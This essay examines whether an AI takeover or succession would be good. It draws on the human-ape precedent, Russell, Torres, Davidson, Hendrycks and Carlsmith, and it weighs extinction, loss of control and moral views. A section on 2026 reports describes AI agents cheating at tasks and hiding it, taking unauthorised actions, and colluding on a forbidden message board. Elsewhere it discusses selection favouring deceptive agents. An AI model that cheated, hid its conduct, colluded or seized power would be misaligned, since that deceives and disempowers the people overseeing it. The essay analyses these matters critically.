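When people call the rise of humans good, they usually mean that it was good for humans. It has been bad for the other great apes, whose species are all now endangered or critically endangered. It remains uncertain whether it was good for all creatures taken together. Whether the human precedent supports rule by AI therefore depends on whose welfare is counted.

| Whose interests count | The rise of humans was | If the cases are alike, the rise of AI would be |
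|---|---|---|
| The newcomers' | good for humans | good for AI systems, if anything can be good for them |
| Those of the displaced | bad for other apes | bad for humans |
| Everyone's alike | uncertain | uncertain |

The argument is reassuring only to someone who imagines himself on the dominant side in both cases. He may agree that the rise of humans was good because he enjoys hospitals and central heating. But if he then takes "the rise of AI would be good" to mean that his own future would be good, he overlooks that humans would now be in the apes' position.

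A successionist can avoid this mistake by using only the last row. Sutton does so when he asks people to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe. Bernard Williams and Korsgaard would say that the universe has no point of view. But even people who think they can judge impartially would have to show that the rise of humans was good by an impartial standard, and the suffering of farmed animals makes this doubtful. If the rise of humans was bad by that standard, the precedent counts against rule by AI.

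Sutton told Patel that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have had every reason to want the tsar gone, but should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. If humans have ruled badly, it is easier to believe that something else could do better, but the human precedent then gives little reason to expect that the next ruler will.

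### How alike the two cases are

People who think the rise of humans was impartially good usually have in mind things like love, music and science, which humans brought with them when they displaced other animals. Newcomers don't always bring such things. Brown tree snakes reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out nearly all of its native forest birds, and few people think this made the island better.

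In a second interview, with Carlsmith, Patel suggested why AI might be more like humans than like snakes. Monkeys would find most human concerns baffling, since we don't think about bananas all day, but we also didn't use our intelligence to pile up useless stone tools in caves. Perhaps greater intelligence tends to produce creativity and beauty, so that even an AI with aims very different from ours would be alien to us only in the way that we are alien to monkeys.

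Any forecast about AI rule based on the human precedent relies on a single case. Humans are the only species to have become this intelligent, and they were already social animals who cared for their young. Nobody can tell from one example whether intelligence or these other traits led to the good that humans have done. Carlsmith suspects that whatever pushes our civilisation towards good things is a contingent fact about it, a "seed of goodness" that wouldn't automatically reappear if humans died out. He doesn't claim to prove this, but it is at least as plausible as the opposite view.

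Our relation to AI systems also differs in several ways from apes' relation to us. One is that apes did nothing to shape human values, whereas developers train AI systems. Patel thinks this gives people an enormous advantage. Parents can only reward or punish a child, but training directly adjusts the numbers inside a model that produce its behaviour. A boy who learns not to hit his sister will probably not shoot strangers when he grows up. Similarly, an AI system that learned to turn down small chances to gain power might turn down large ones.

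Carlsmith answered with a thought experiment in which you wake up to find that Nazi children are using machine learning methods to train you to be a good Nazi. You can understand their rules perfectly without agreeing with any of them. When the children stage a fake opportunity to defect to the Allies, you recognize that it is fake and don't defect, so they learn nothing about what you would do with a real one.

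Patel objected that an AI system doesn't start out as an adult with its own values, but is more like a toddler whom the children bully for years and who might well grow up to be a Nazi. Carlsmith agreed that much of the hope lies in this difference, because people needn't outwit a system that never has both very different values and enough knowledge to hide them. This gives people an advantage the apes didn't have, but they have to use it early, and Carlsmith worries that there is so little science of what motivates these models.

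Sutton gives design even more weight. He told Patel that humans can have children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas we will understand the minds we design. This isn't true yet, because developers train today's models without knowing in detail how they work. If it became true, the human precedent would be a worse guide, since humans belong to the age that Sutton thinks is ending.

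Most AI systems inherit something from us because they learn from human writing, but this does not guarantee that they would treat us well. Humans and chimpanzees inherited a great deal from their common ancestor, yet American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis because their bodies are so like ours.

Talk of children and offspring obscures another difference, which is that humans displaced their evolutionary cousins rather than their own ancestors, who gradually turned into later humans. When he and Patel discussed future generations, Sutton wondered whether we might be like the Neanderthals, who he said gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. In fact, Neanderthals were close relatives of our ancestors and died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe.

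The distinction matters because some people in Silicon Valley want humans to turn into something else. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many of them reject successionism but hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. Torres counts this as a wish for human extinction too, because biological humans would disappear. Still, people who hope to merge with machines see themselves as ancestors, while successionists are content for humans to be cousins. Most people would find it easier to accept being ancestors, provided nobody forced it on them.

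Finally, apes had no chance to prevent the rise of humans, but people can still decide whether to build AI systems that could rule them. Sutton doubts this. He gave Patel four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
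4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans who have used AI to enhance themselves. These outcomes are very different, and someone who accepted all four claims could still try to bring about the second.

The first claim also proves less than Sutton needs, because the lack of a world government makes agreement difficult but not impossible. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though no central authority existed then either. An agreement to limit AI would be much harder to reach, since AI is worth far more money than aerosol propellants.

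Even if succession were inevitable, that would be no reason to welcome it. Californians are sure another big earthquake will come, and they respond by bolting their houses to the foundations. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary. That condition is humane, but people can't meaningfully volunteer for something that will happen whatever they decide.

### Tame or wild

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise another objection to the comparison. Natural selection shaped both humans and apes, and it favoured animals that looked after themselves and their relatives, often at the expense of others. But developers choose which AI systems to keep, and they can choose docile ones. Boudry and Friederich think this is more like domestication. Wolves hunt for themselves, but people have bred dogs to herd sheep without eating them. In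 a Siberian experiment, researchers simply bred from the tamest foxes, and within a few generations they had foxes that sought out human company.

They are replying to Hendrycks, who argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection will act on AI systems whether or not anyone intends it. Selection needs only three conditions, all of which are likely to hold: the systems must differ from one another, new systems must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others.

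Suppose a dozen companies use AI agents to win customers. One company's agents wait for a manager's approval before every decision, while another's act at once and hide their mistakes. If the second company wins more business, others will copy its agents. After many rounds of copying, the most common agents may be deceptive and hard to control, although every manager would have preferred honest ones. Hendrycks expects military competition to have similar effects.

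Boudry and Friederich reply that people still do the selecting even in a ruthless market, and that customers may well want obedient systems. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

Poultry breeding suggests that both sides are partly right. Breeders are intelligent and have a clear purpose, but when they chose the individual hens that laid the most eggs, they tended to favour aggressive birds, some of which did well by attacking their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages of hens that laid well together, and deaths fell sharply within a few generations. Human selection can therefore produce gentle animals, but only if breeders measure the right thing. An AI company that judges its agents by how many tasks they complete may also get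 agents that cheat.

Boudry and Friederich's argument doesn't help successionists even if it is right. Dogs are gentle with people partly because people have kept control of their breeding, and dogs don't rule people. Sutton wants people to stop treating powerful AI systems as inferiors and let them go their own way. On the domestication account, this would mean giving up the control that had made the systems safe.

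### Being glad to exist

Even if the two cases were alike in every way that mattered, the argument could still go wrong in its last step. Carlsmith described the mistake to Patel, but made clear he wasn't accusing him of it. People who make it think of themselves as created by evolution, or by imaginary monkeys who invented humans. They are happy to exist, and happy that their values differ from their creator's. They conclude that if they become creators, they should be just as happy with a creation whose values differ from theirs.

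This doesn't follow, because the gladness depends on whether a person exists because of a change or is displaced by it. Consider a woman whose father left his first wife and married her mother. She is glad that he did, since she wouldn't exist otherwise. But if her own husband leaves her, nobody would tell her to be pleased because he might have delightful children with his new wife. Like the young mother in Wallace's example, she is glad of a past choice because she is attached to what came of it, and she has no such attachment to her husband's future children.

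Successionists might answer that they are judging impartially. They think the rise of humans was good because it brought love and music into the world, and that an AI system that brought more of them would be good for the same reason. This answer avoids Carlsmith's objection, but it makes the precedent almost useless, because the case now depends on whether a particular AI system would bring these things, and we can't learn that from the history of apes and humans.

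Carlsmith expects even good futures to be weird, and thinks we might be bad at recognising them. A visitor might be unable to check a future civilisation's answer to a hard mathematical problem, but it would still matter whether the answer was right. He thinks the same is true of values. A strange civilisation might have grown out of ours through changes that we would have endorsed on reflection, or it might have drifted into something meaningless. The difference would matter even if a visitor couldn't tell which had happened.

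Some people argue that because humans pushed other animals aside without asking them, it would only be fair if something superior did the same to us. Kulveit lists this sort of guilt among the ideas that successionists can draw on. But someone who cheats a fraudster out of his savings still commits fraud, and the fraudster's victims are no better off. Likewise, an AI takeover wouldn't compensate gorillas for their lost forests. It would give them a new ruler, which might treat them worse.

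### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws a warning from the same history. About ten million years ago, he writes in *Human Compatible* (2019), the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what we decide. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines, and calls this the gorilla problem. Patel quotes Carlsmith's shorter version: "A monkey should be careful before inventing humans."

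Mountain gorillas are faring better than many other apes. Just over a thousand live in the wild, and their numbers have risen since the 1980s because rangers guard them, vets treat their injuries and tourists pay to see them. They will keep doing well only as long as people stay interested. A human population that depended on the goodwill of an AI system could be in much the same position.

Russell's warning rests on a weaker claim about history than the encouraging argument does. He needs only the fact that the more capable species ended up deciding what happened to the less capable one. He doesn't have to show that the rise of humans was bad, or that AI systems would have characters like ours. Someone who thinks human civilisation is magnificent can accept this, because gorillas still had good reason to fear that civilisation.

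Russell's comparison also has limits, since gorillas' ancestors didn't design us. Russell agrees and bases his hopes on this difference. He wants developers to build systems that aim only to satisfy human preferences and are never certain what those preferences are. Such a system would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because they might know something it doesn't. Conitzer's ants suggest how hard it could be for a much weaker party to get this design right, but humans have a chance to try that gorillas never had.

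### Why successionism appeals to people

The argument from precedent seems weak, yet some intelligent people find successionism attractive. Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, proposes that ideas are rather like organisms, which spread when they suit their surroundings, whether or not they are true. An idea spreads more easily if it relieves an uncomfortable tension between other beliefs.

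He thinks AI produces a lot of such tension. Most people who build powerful AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to imagine that machines will make human skills obsolete, and frightening to imagine that everyone might die. People want to be on the winning side. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI could end it.

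Successionism relieves all of these tensions. It lets a programmer believe she is a hero, history is on her side, and the future will be good even without humans. Kulveit thinks people build the view from existing attitudes, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to speciesism, and the belief that progress can't be stopped. He expects AI systems to spread milder versions of it, since a chatbot that persuades users it is conscious may win their loyalty.

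The explanation fits some people better than others. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI lab who expects humanity to lose control permanently. He told her that he would have preferred another outcome but that nobody could stop this one. He seems to have found some comfort in believing it was inevitable, but hardly any in seeing himself as heroic. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when far fewer people worried that AI would destroy humanity, so he probably had much less anxiety to relieve.

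Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but says that his explanation isn't meant to show this. He gives his reasons for rejecting it in an appendix. One is that humans are nowhere near the limits of their own wisdom, so any decision to hand over the world should wait. Another is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then write as though they had shown that the kind we are likely to get would be good.

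He is right to keep the two tasks separate, because a convenient belief can still be true. A man who sells sun cream has a motive for believing that people should wear it, and he is correct, but we have to look at the evidence about skin cancer to know that. Sutton's and Faggella's reasons also have to be judged on their merits, whatever motives the two men may have.

One reader objected that almost the same essay could explain away concern about AI safety. Those who warn of catastrophe also get to feel like heroes, and they may enjoy knowing something terrible that others have missed. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat similar concerns about how belief in AI doom spreads. If such explanations were enough to refute a view, they would refute the views of both sides.

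Knowing why a belief is attractive can still affect how much weight to give its supporters' opinions. If AI developers would be drawn to successionism whether or not it was true, then support from some of them is poor evidence for it. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear its case, even though the company may be in the right.

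## Judging an AI takeover

Neither the history of humans and apes nor the motives of successionists can tell us whether rule by AI would be good. We have to ask what a takeover would do, and it could be bad in four quite different ways:

- People might die.
- The survivors might lose control of their own lives or of humanity's future.
- The AI systems would wrong people by seizing power without their permission.
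- The future might be less valuable than the one humans would have made.

A coup can be peaceful and improve people's lives but still be illegitimate. Suppose a general overthrows an elected government without killing anyone, then runs the hospitals so well that far fewer children die. The country's future looks better than before, but the citizens have lost their say in how they are governed, and the general had no right to take it from them.

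An AI takeover could also lead to an impartially good world. The complaint about a less valuable future would then disappear, at least for people who measure value by welfare, but the other three complaints could remain.

If a takeover killed all 8.1 billion people now alive, and each would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, they would lose about 320 billion years of life in total. A trillion happy AI systems would live that many years in about four months, so a total utilitarian could soon regard the deaths as outweighed. But none of those years would go to the people who died, so someone who denies that one person's gain can make up for another's loss would still count 8.1 billion losses.

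Humans could still lose control even if an AI takeover killed nobody and the new rulers were kind. Most adults would refuse to let a wise stranger choose their job and their spouse, even if they believed the stranger would choose well, which suggests that control matters in itself. Some people think losing it matters only when it makes lives go worse. Seizing power would also still be wrong, except on the view that good results are enough to make an act right.

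### Torres's three positions on extinction

Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, has sorted views about the worst case, in which a superintelligent AI system (one far cleverer than any human) kills everybody. The sorting relies on a distinction between *going extinct*, an event, and *being extinct*, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. They disagree about whether being extinct would make things worse, make them better or make no difference.

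On *equivalence views*, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and deaths that lead to it, so the last death matters no more than the one before. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications.

On *further-loss views*, being extinct is bad as well, because it rules out everything people would have gone on to enjoy or achieve. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan, who calculated that there would be 500 trillion future people if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and lives of 100 years. That is more than 60,000 for each person alive now. Other further-loss theorists care more about unfinished projects, such as a complete science of the universe, or about art that nobody would be left to look after.

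*Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue existing, because human life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to the rest of nature. Most of them still condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, wants humanity to end only through people choosing not to have children.

All three positions therefore condemn a violent takeover, but they differ about gentler ones. Torres imagines a system that persuades everybody to stop having children. If its arguments were honest and nobody felt forced, an equivalence theorist would have no objection and a pro-extinctionist would be pleased, but a further-loss theorist would call the resulting extinction a tragedy. Torres also considers a system that kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Equivalence theorists would disagree among themselves about this case,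 because some follow Epicurus in thinking that death can't harm the person who dies.

How we judge a takeover also depends on who counts as human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include an AI system that killed us. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. So two people can agree that we must prevent human extinction but disagree about whether a takeover that wiped out our species would count as human extinction.

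An AI takeover might not give pro-extinctionists what they want. Their case depends on human extinction reducing suffering or damage, but the AI systems would remain. If those systems could suffer, the suffering might continue on a larger scale, and if they covered the land with data centres, the forests would be no better off.

The three positions deal with deaths and the value of the future, and much less with a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless. Torres also focuses on whether extinction would be bad and mostly sets aside whether causing it would be wrong.

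Murilo Vilaça (2026), whose proposal for robot successors Torres had criticised, replied sharply in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*. He objects that Torres accuses philosophers of lacking a good framework without reviewing what they have written. His own searches for work on superintelligence and theoretical frameworks found 259 and 174 results. He also complains that Torres relies on imagined scenarios instead of evidence and doesn't explain why these three positions are the main ones.

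The last complaint seems too harsh. If going extinct is bad, being extinct must make things worse, make them better or make no difference, unless the two states can't be compared. The objection to imagined scenarios is fair when the question is how much to worry about superintelligence compared with other threats. It has less force here, because we can ask how bad an event would be without knowing how likely it is. Search results don't show much, since a paper can contain the right words and still not answer the question.

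Vilaça has a stronger case when he objects to the label "digital eugenics". Torres applied it to the sort of successors that Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza discussed, and elsewhere described digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça points out that he and Lavazza did not propose this. They wanted to save something of value if humanity was already certain to die out.

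### Compared with what

How bad an AI takeover would be also depends on what would happen without one. A takeover would look terrible compared with a future in which humans keep control and use it well, but it might look much less terrible if the alternative were a dictator using obedient AI to rule everyone forever.

The second possibility means that even aligned AI could be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AI might take power for itself, while aligned AI might help a few people take it. A would-be tyrant needs a system that reliably follows orders, so some work that makes an AI takeover less likely could make a human takeover more likely. They think better security and good government could reduce the danger of misuse without making AI systems harder to align.

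Governments often compare an AI takeover with a different outcome, dominance by a rival country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a warning that officials might reason like the people in the Cold War who said "Better dead than Red". A government that finds losing to a rival unbearable may accept a large risk of losing control of AI in order to build it first.

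The slogan can change whether a country should race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if the country doesn't race, there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will dominate the world and a 5 per cent chance of an AI takeover. If it does race, each chance is 20 per cent. If an AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 and the rival's dominance as a loss of 50, the expected loss is 25 without a race and 30 with one, so the country should hold back. But if the rival's dominance also counts as a loss of 100, the expected losses are 45 and 40, and racing looks better.

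The slogan is hard to defend if the takeover would kill everyone. Citizens of a defeated country may live to see its government fall, as many people in eastern Europe did in 1989. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence, but fear it might start if it came to believe America was.

### Whether a human tyrant would be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards preferring a takeover by an AI system to one by a small group of people using AI, if one of the two is going to happen. Most of us would probably choose the people. Forethought, the research group that published the note, describes it as rough.

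He starts from the claim that present AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than people. Much as Boudry and Friederich do, he argues that this is because evolution often rewarded selfishness, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful and decent. Developers can also watch AI systems far more closely than anyone can watch a child.

An AI takeover should be judged by the kind of system that would seize power, not by the average system. Suppose nine of ten possible AI systems score 9 out of 10 for goodness and one scores 0, while nine of ten possible people score 5 and one scores 2. The AI systems are much better on average (8.1 against 4.7). But if only the worst of each group would seize power, the human usurper would be better than the AI one.

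Davidson accepts that this makes an AI takeover more worrying, but gives reasons to limit that worry. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on their ultimate goals than on how much they respect laws and other people's freedom. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make a system accept human control, but they might still have made it care about human happiness. The humans most likely to seize the world are ruthless and self-obsessed, and some would enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which an AI system probably wouldn't. He also expects an AI system to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them equally well.

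Davidson concedes that people are often cruel because it gets them what they want, so a tyrant who already had everything might have less reason to be cruel. He also warns that developers will increasingly train AI systems on long tasks that a computer marks automatically, which rewards completing the task more than being nice.

### How AI agents behaved in 2026

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Davidson was right to worry. The security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), puts the worst model's rate at 62.8 per cent.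 The article also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

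The most striking case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used a message board they weren't supposed to have. Agents worked together for days on ways to cheat in a test. At least one agent recognised what was going on as malicious and refused to join in.

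This badly weakens the premise that AI systems are kinder than people, if the premise covers how they act when carrying out tasks as well as how they talk. A model that is patient with a grieving widow in a chat can still break rules to finish a task when it runs as an agent. The agents also cooperated with one another against the wishes of the people in charge, as they would in a takeover.

But the evidence doesn't show that AI systems are worse than people. Nobody gave the same tests to humans, many of whom cheat when they think they can get away with it. Cheating in a test is also very different from cruelty, and the agents seem to have been trying to do well at their task, not to hurt anyone. Models differ so much that it makes little sense to talk about how kind "AI" is. The best results are encouraging, though Rendall and colleagues note that advanced systems can often recognise a test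 and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

So it is hard to say which takeover would be worse. The worst human rulers would probably be crueller than an AI system, but like Stalin, they would need a habitable planet and would probably want some other people around. An indifferent AI system might not leave anyone alive. People most afraid of extinction should therefore fear the AI system more, though those who think suffering is much worse than death might reasonably fear the human rulers more.

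### The case for handing over on purpose

Some people think humans should give up control deliberately. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for this in a guest post written during a stay at Forethought. The blogger isn't defending a seizure of power, or a transfer to whatever AI system happens to exist. People should hand over most important decisions only once AI systems meet six conditions:

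1. They have no hidden aims.
2. They are good at moral philosophy and willing to change their minds.
3. They don't want to fix their present values for ever.
4. Their preferences are consistent.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions that people give them.
6. They have already done well at less important work, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks such systems would be wiser, more virtuous and much quicker than any human government. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so ours probably does too. People rarely change their behaviour much when someone shows them they are wrong. If an AI adviser proved that wild animals' suffering matters enormously, voters would probably ignore the proof.

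The blogger describes three possible futures. In the best, reflective AI systems discover the moral truth and act on it. If there is no moral truth, they work out a compromise between the values that people would hold after careful thought. If humans keep control, the likely result is a world that nobody has planned very well by any standard. The blogger guesses that the compromise is worth less than a tenth of the best future, and the world under human control less than a tenth of the compromise. If so, human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the best future's value. Much of the argument's urgency depends on these guesses.

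#### Whether people would lose their say

One objection to an AI takeover is that most humans would no longer have any part in important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog answers that far more beings might be excluded if humans stayed in charge, because nearly all future minds may be digital and humans could easily deny them any rights. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds votes, since they would soon outnumber us. Humans could still run the solar system as they liked while AI systems looked after the rest of space. The blogger also suggests that good decisions may matter more than who makes them. Children already can't vote, and adults leave most decisions to representatives.

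The offer of the solar system is generous, and would meet much of the objection if people could rely on it. The comparison with representatives is less convincing, because voters can vote them out. Bentham's Bulldog would ideally like an early handover to be reversible, but it could hardly stay reversible if AI systems had most of the votes. A company could also make a billion copies of its own system before an election.

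The point about digital minds overlooks the possibility that people might not create them. A couple who can't afford to look after a child may decide not to have one, without depriving anybody of anything. Humans could likewise wait to create digital minds until they are ready to treat them fairly. Total utilitarians would regret the happy lives that nobody had created, but their complaint wouldn't be that anyone had been disenfranchised.

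#### Whether we would like the results

Another objection is that AI systems might discover moral truths that we would find strange or horrible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will change beyond recognition anyway unless somebody fixes them in place, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on everyone who came after them. If values are going to change, careful thought is a better way for them to change than competition, which favours whatever spreads fastest.

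The blogger also argues that we have a reason to want what we would want if we were wiser. If you learn that your drink is poisoned, you stop wanting it, and drinking it was a bad idea even before you knew. Likewise, people who learned that their values were mistaken should follow the better ones.

This works if we can tell that the adviser is right. We can test a drink for poison, and a weak chess player can see that a grandmaster wins, but moral philosophy has no such test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems have become better at it than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about most of the questions whose answers they would be judging. An AI system might impress them by being clever or by sharing their opinions, even if it were wrong. The blogger admits that this is a difficult problem and promises to discuss it elsewhere.

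People persuaded by the argument could accept much of it without giving up control. They could ask AI systems for moral advice, publish it and see whether others came to agree. The blogger expects this to be too slow and thinks people would reject the advice they most needed. That may be true, but people who couldn't follow the reasons for some advice would again be unable to tell whether it was wise.

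### Why agreement matters

Whatever its faults, an agreed transfer of power would be very different from a takeover. A surgeon might operate equally well on a patient who consented to an anaesthetic and on one whom a stranger had drugged unconscious, but only the second patient has been wronged. Similarly, people who chose to hand over power would be using their control of the future one last time, while people subjected to a takeover would lose that control without choosing to.

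Agreement also lets people test the systems, set limits and begin with small decisions before handing over more power. A seizure of power skips these steps. It is also evidence against the system that carries it out, because a system that respected people would have asked first. If the result turned out well, the people who lived under it would have been lucky.

It is hard to say what would count as agreement. Eight billion people would never all say yes, and even a large majority might have no right to give away the future of everyone else. A vote would also mean little if AI systems had manipulated the voters. And consent removes only one of the four kinds of badness, since people who freely chose the wrong successor could still die or leave behind a worthless future.

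### When nobody seizes power and nobody gives it away

The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't fit either case. No AI system breaks the law, and no government asks its citizens whether they want machines to run things. A bank replaces its loan officers, a ministry lets a program draft its regulations, and a general buys drones because the enemy has them. Each decision may be sensible by itself. Similarly, a town's shops can close because everybody starts buying online, even though most people would have voted to keep them.

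Governments are a particular worry because they depend on their citizens for security as well as taxes. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but a state that relied on machines for its security would not need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needed its people to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to understand the law and work out how to change it.

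The obvious remedies can make things worse. If people lost their jobs, the state could tax AI companies and give everybody an income. This would help people as long as the state was well disposed towards them, but they would rely entirely on a state that no longer needed anything from them.

Nobody would have committed the wrong of seizing power, but the other three kinds of badness could all occur. People might lose control as completely as in a takeover, and the poorest might eventually starve. In one respect this is more dangerous than a coup, because people may never have a moment when they can see what is happening and refuse. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a good handover might also be gradual, much as each generation takes over from the last, but expects some clear decisions along the way, such as whether to give AI systems control of the courts. If so, people should treat those decisions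 as choices about whether to hand over power, rather than as routine automation.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

So far we have mostly assumed that an AI system with strange aims would be dangerous. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith questions whether the strange aims are what we object to. Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Carlsmith thinks people have two separate worries about it. They fear that it would kill them and take what they own, and they fear that its values, rather than theirs, would shape the future.

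He imagines a group of humans who are honest, kind and law-abiding, but who love paperclips and spend all their spare money on them. Most of us would think this odd and leave them alone. Clippy is an enemy because it ignores *boundaries*, the limits that let people with different values live side by side, such as property, consent and control over one's own body.

In theory, a total utilitarian with enough power could be just as dangerous as Clippy, the paperclip-maximizing AI, even though its values sound nicer. Human bodies are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so it could kill us to replace us with something more efficient. Niceness, as Carlsmith uses the word, instead means giving some weight to what others want because they want it, even when you would prefer something else.

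Carlsmith then makes the case harder by supposing that the paperclip lovers are also clever and hard-working, and that over several decades they become the most powerful group on Earth without cheating anybody. Everyone else keeps a large, secure space to live as they please, but most of the galaxies go to paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of thing as an invasion. You may shoot at an army that comes to kill you, but not at a rival who is about to settle an empty island you had hoped to use better.

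This helps to explain why a system with alien aims need not be an enemy. If it kept its promises and left people enough to live on, they could trade with it and live beside it. However, it is a premise of the story that the paperclip lovers will never turn on their neighbours. People facing a real AI system couldn't be sure of that, and the 2026 evidence suggests that some systems don't yet stay within even simple boundaries.

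#### What humans would owe in return

Carlsmith argues that boundaries also protect AI systems, if those systems are moral patients. If we already share the world with intelligent AI systems whose welfare matters, excluding them from decisions because they aren't human would be speciesism. Excluding them because their values differ from ours would give us an excuse to exclude many humans too. He thinks they should have some stake in the future, though nobody has to tolerate murder, slavery or torture, no matter who wants them.

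He is open to extending some of this respect even to systems that aren't conscious, because we understand consciousness so poorly. That is more doubtful, because if nothing matters to a system, it is hard to see how taking something away from it could wrong it. There might still be practical reasons for keeping promises to it.

A stake isn't the same as control, but AI systems can be copied, so a minority of them could soon become a majority. Carlsmith doesn't offer a plan for this, and agrees with those who say it would be better not to create such beings until we are much more prepared.

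Treating AI systems fairly could also make people safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that humans might attack an AI system because they feared it, and the system might attack first because it expected them to, even if both would rather cooperate. A system that could get part of what it wanted peacefully would have less reason to risk attacking. Fair treatment would work best while the two sides had roughly equal power, which may not last long.

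Respect for boundaries isn't enough for a good future, as Carlsmith himself says. Somebody with enough power also has to want love, joy and beauty. Otherwise these could disappear without anybody breaking a law, because those who cared about them had sold their property or died out.

He also suggests testing humans by asking whether aliens who were about to create us would have reason to be afraid. Our treatment of hens is evidence that they would.

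### Verdicts

The table applies the main moral views to two takeovers. In the first, an AI system with broadly human aims seizes power but kills nobody. It looks after people well and creates many more conscious beings with happy lives. In the second, a system with alien aims kills everyone to take the resources they live on, and uses those resources to make something no human would value.

Both columns compare the takeover with a future in which humans keep control and do a reasonable but imperfect job. If the alternative were permanent rule by a cruel dictator, most verdicts on the first takeover would be more favorable. A real system might also fall between the two, for instance by having alien aims but leaving people alone.

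| Moral view | Broadly human aims | Alien aims |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Good if it creates more welfare than humans would have | Very bad, unless the new world happens to contain a great deal of happiness |
| Equivalence view | No extinction to object to, though other harms still count | Very bad because of the suffering and deaths |
| Further-loss view | Little lost, and perhaps something gained | Catastrophic, mainly because of the lost future |
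| Pro-extinctionism | No improvement, because humans live on | The killing is terrible, and the aftermath is better only if AI does less harm than humans did |
| Respect for rights and boundaries | Wrong, even if the results are good | Gravely wrong, and people may fight back |
| Republican freedom | Bad, because people live at the system's mercy | Very bad, because people were at its mercy and it had none |
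| Loyalty to humans | Bad, though perhaps not worth a war | Very bad, and worth almost any resistance |
| Korsgaard's view | Good for some creatures and bad for others, with no total to settle the matter | Very bad for everyone it kills, which is reason enough to condemn it |
| Concern mainly for animals | Possibly good, if the system ends factory farming | Unclear, because farming would end but wild animals might die too |
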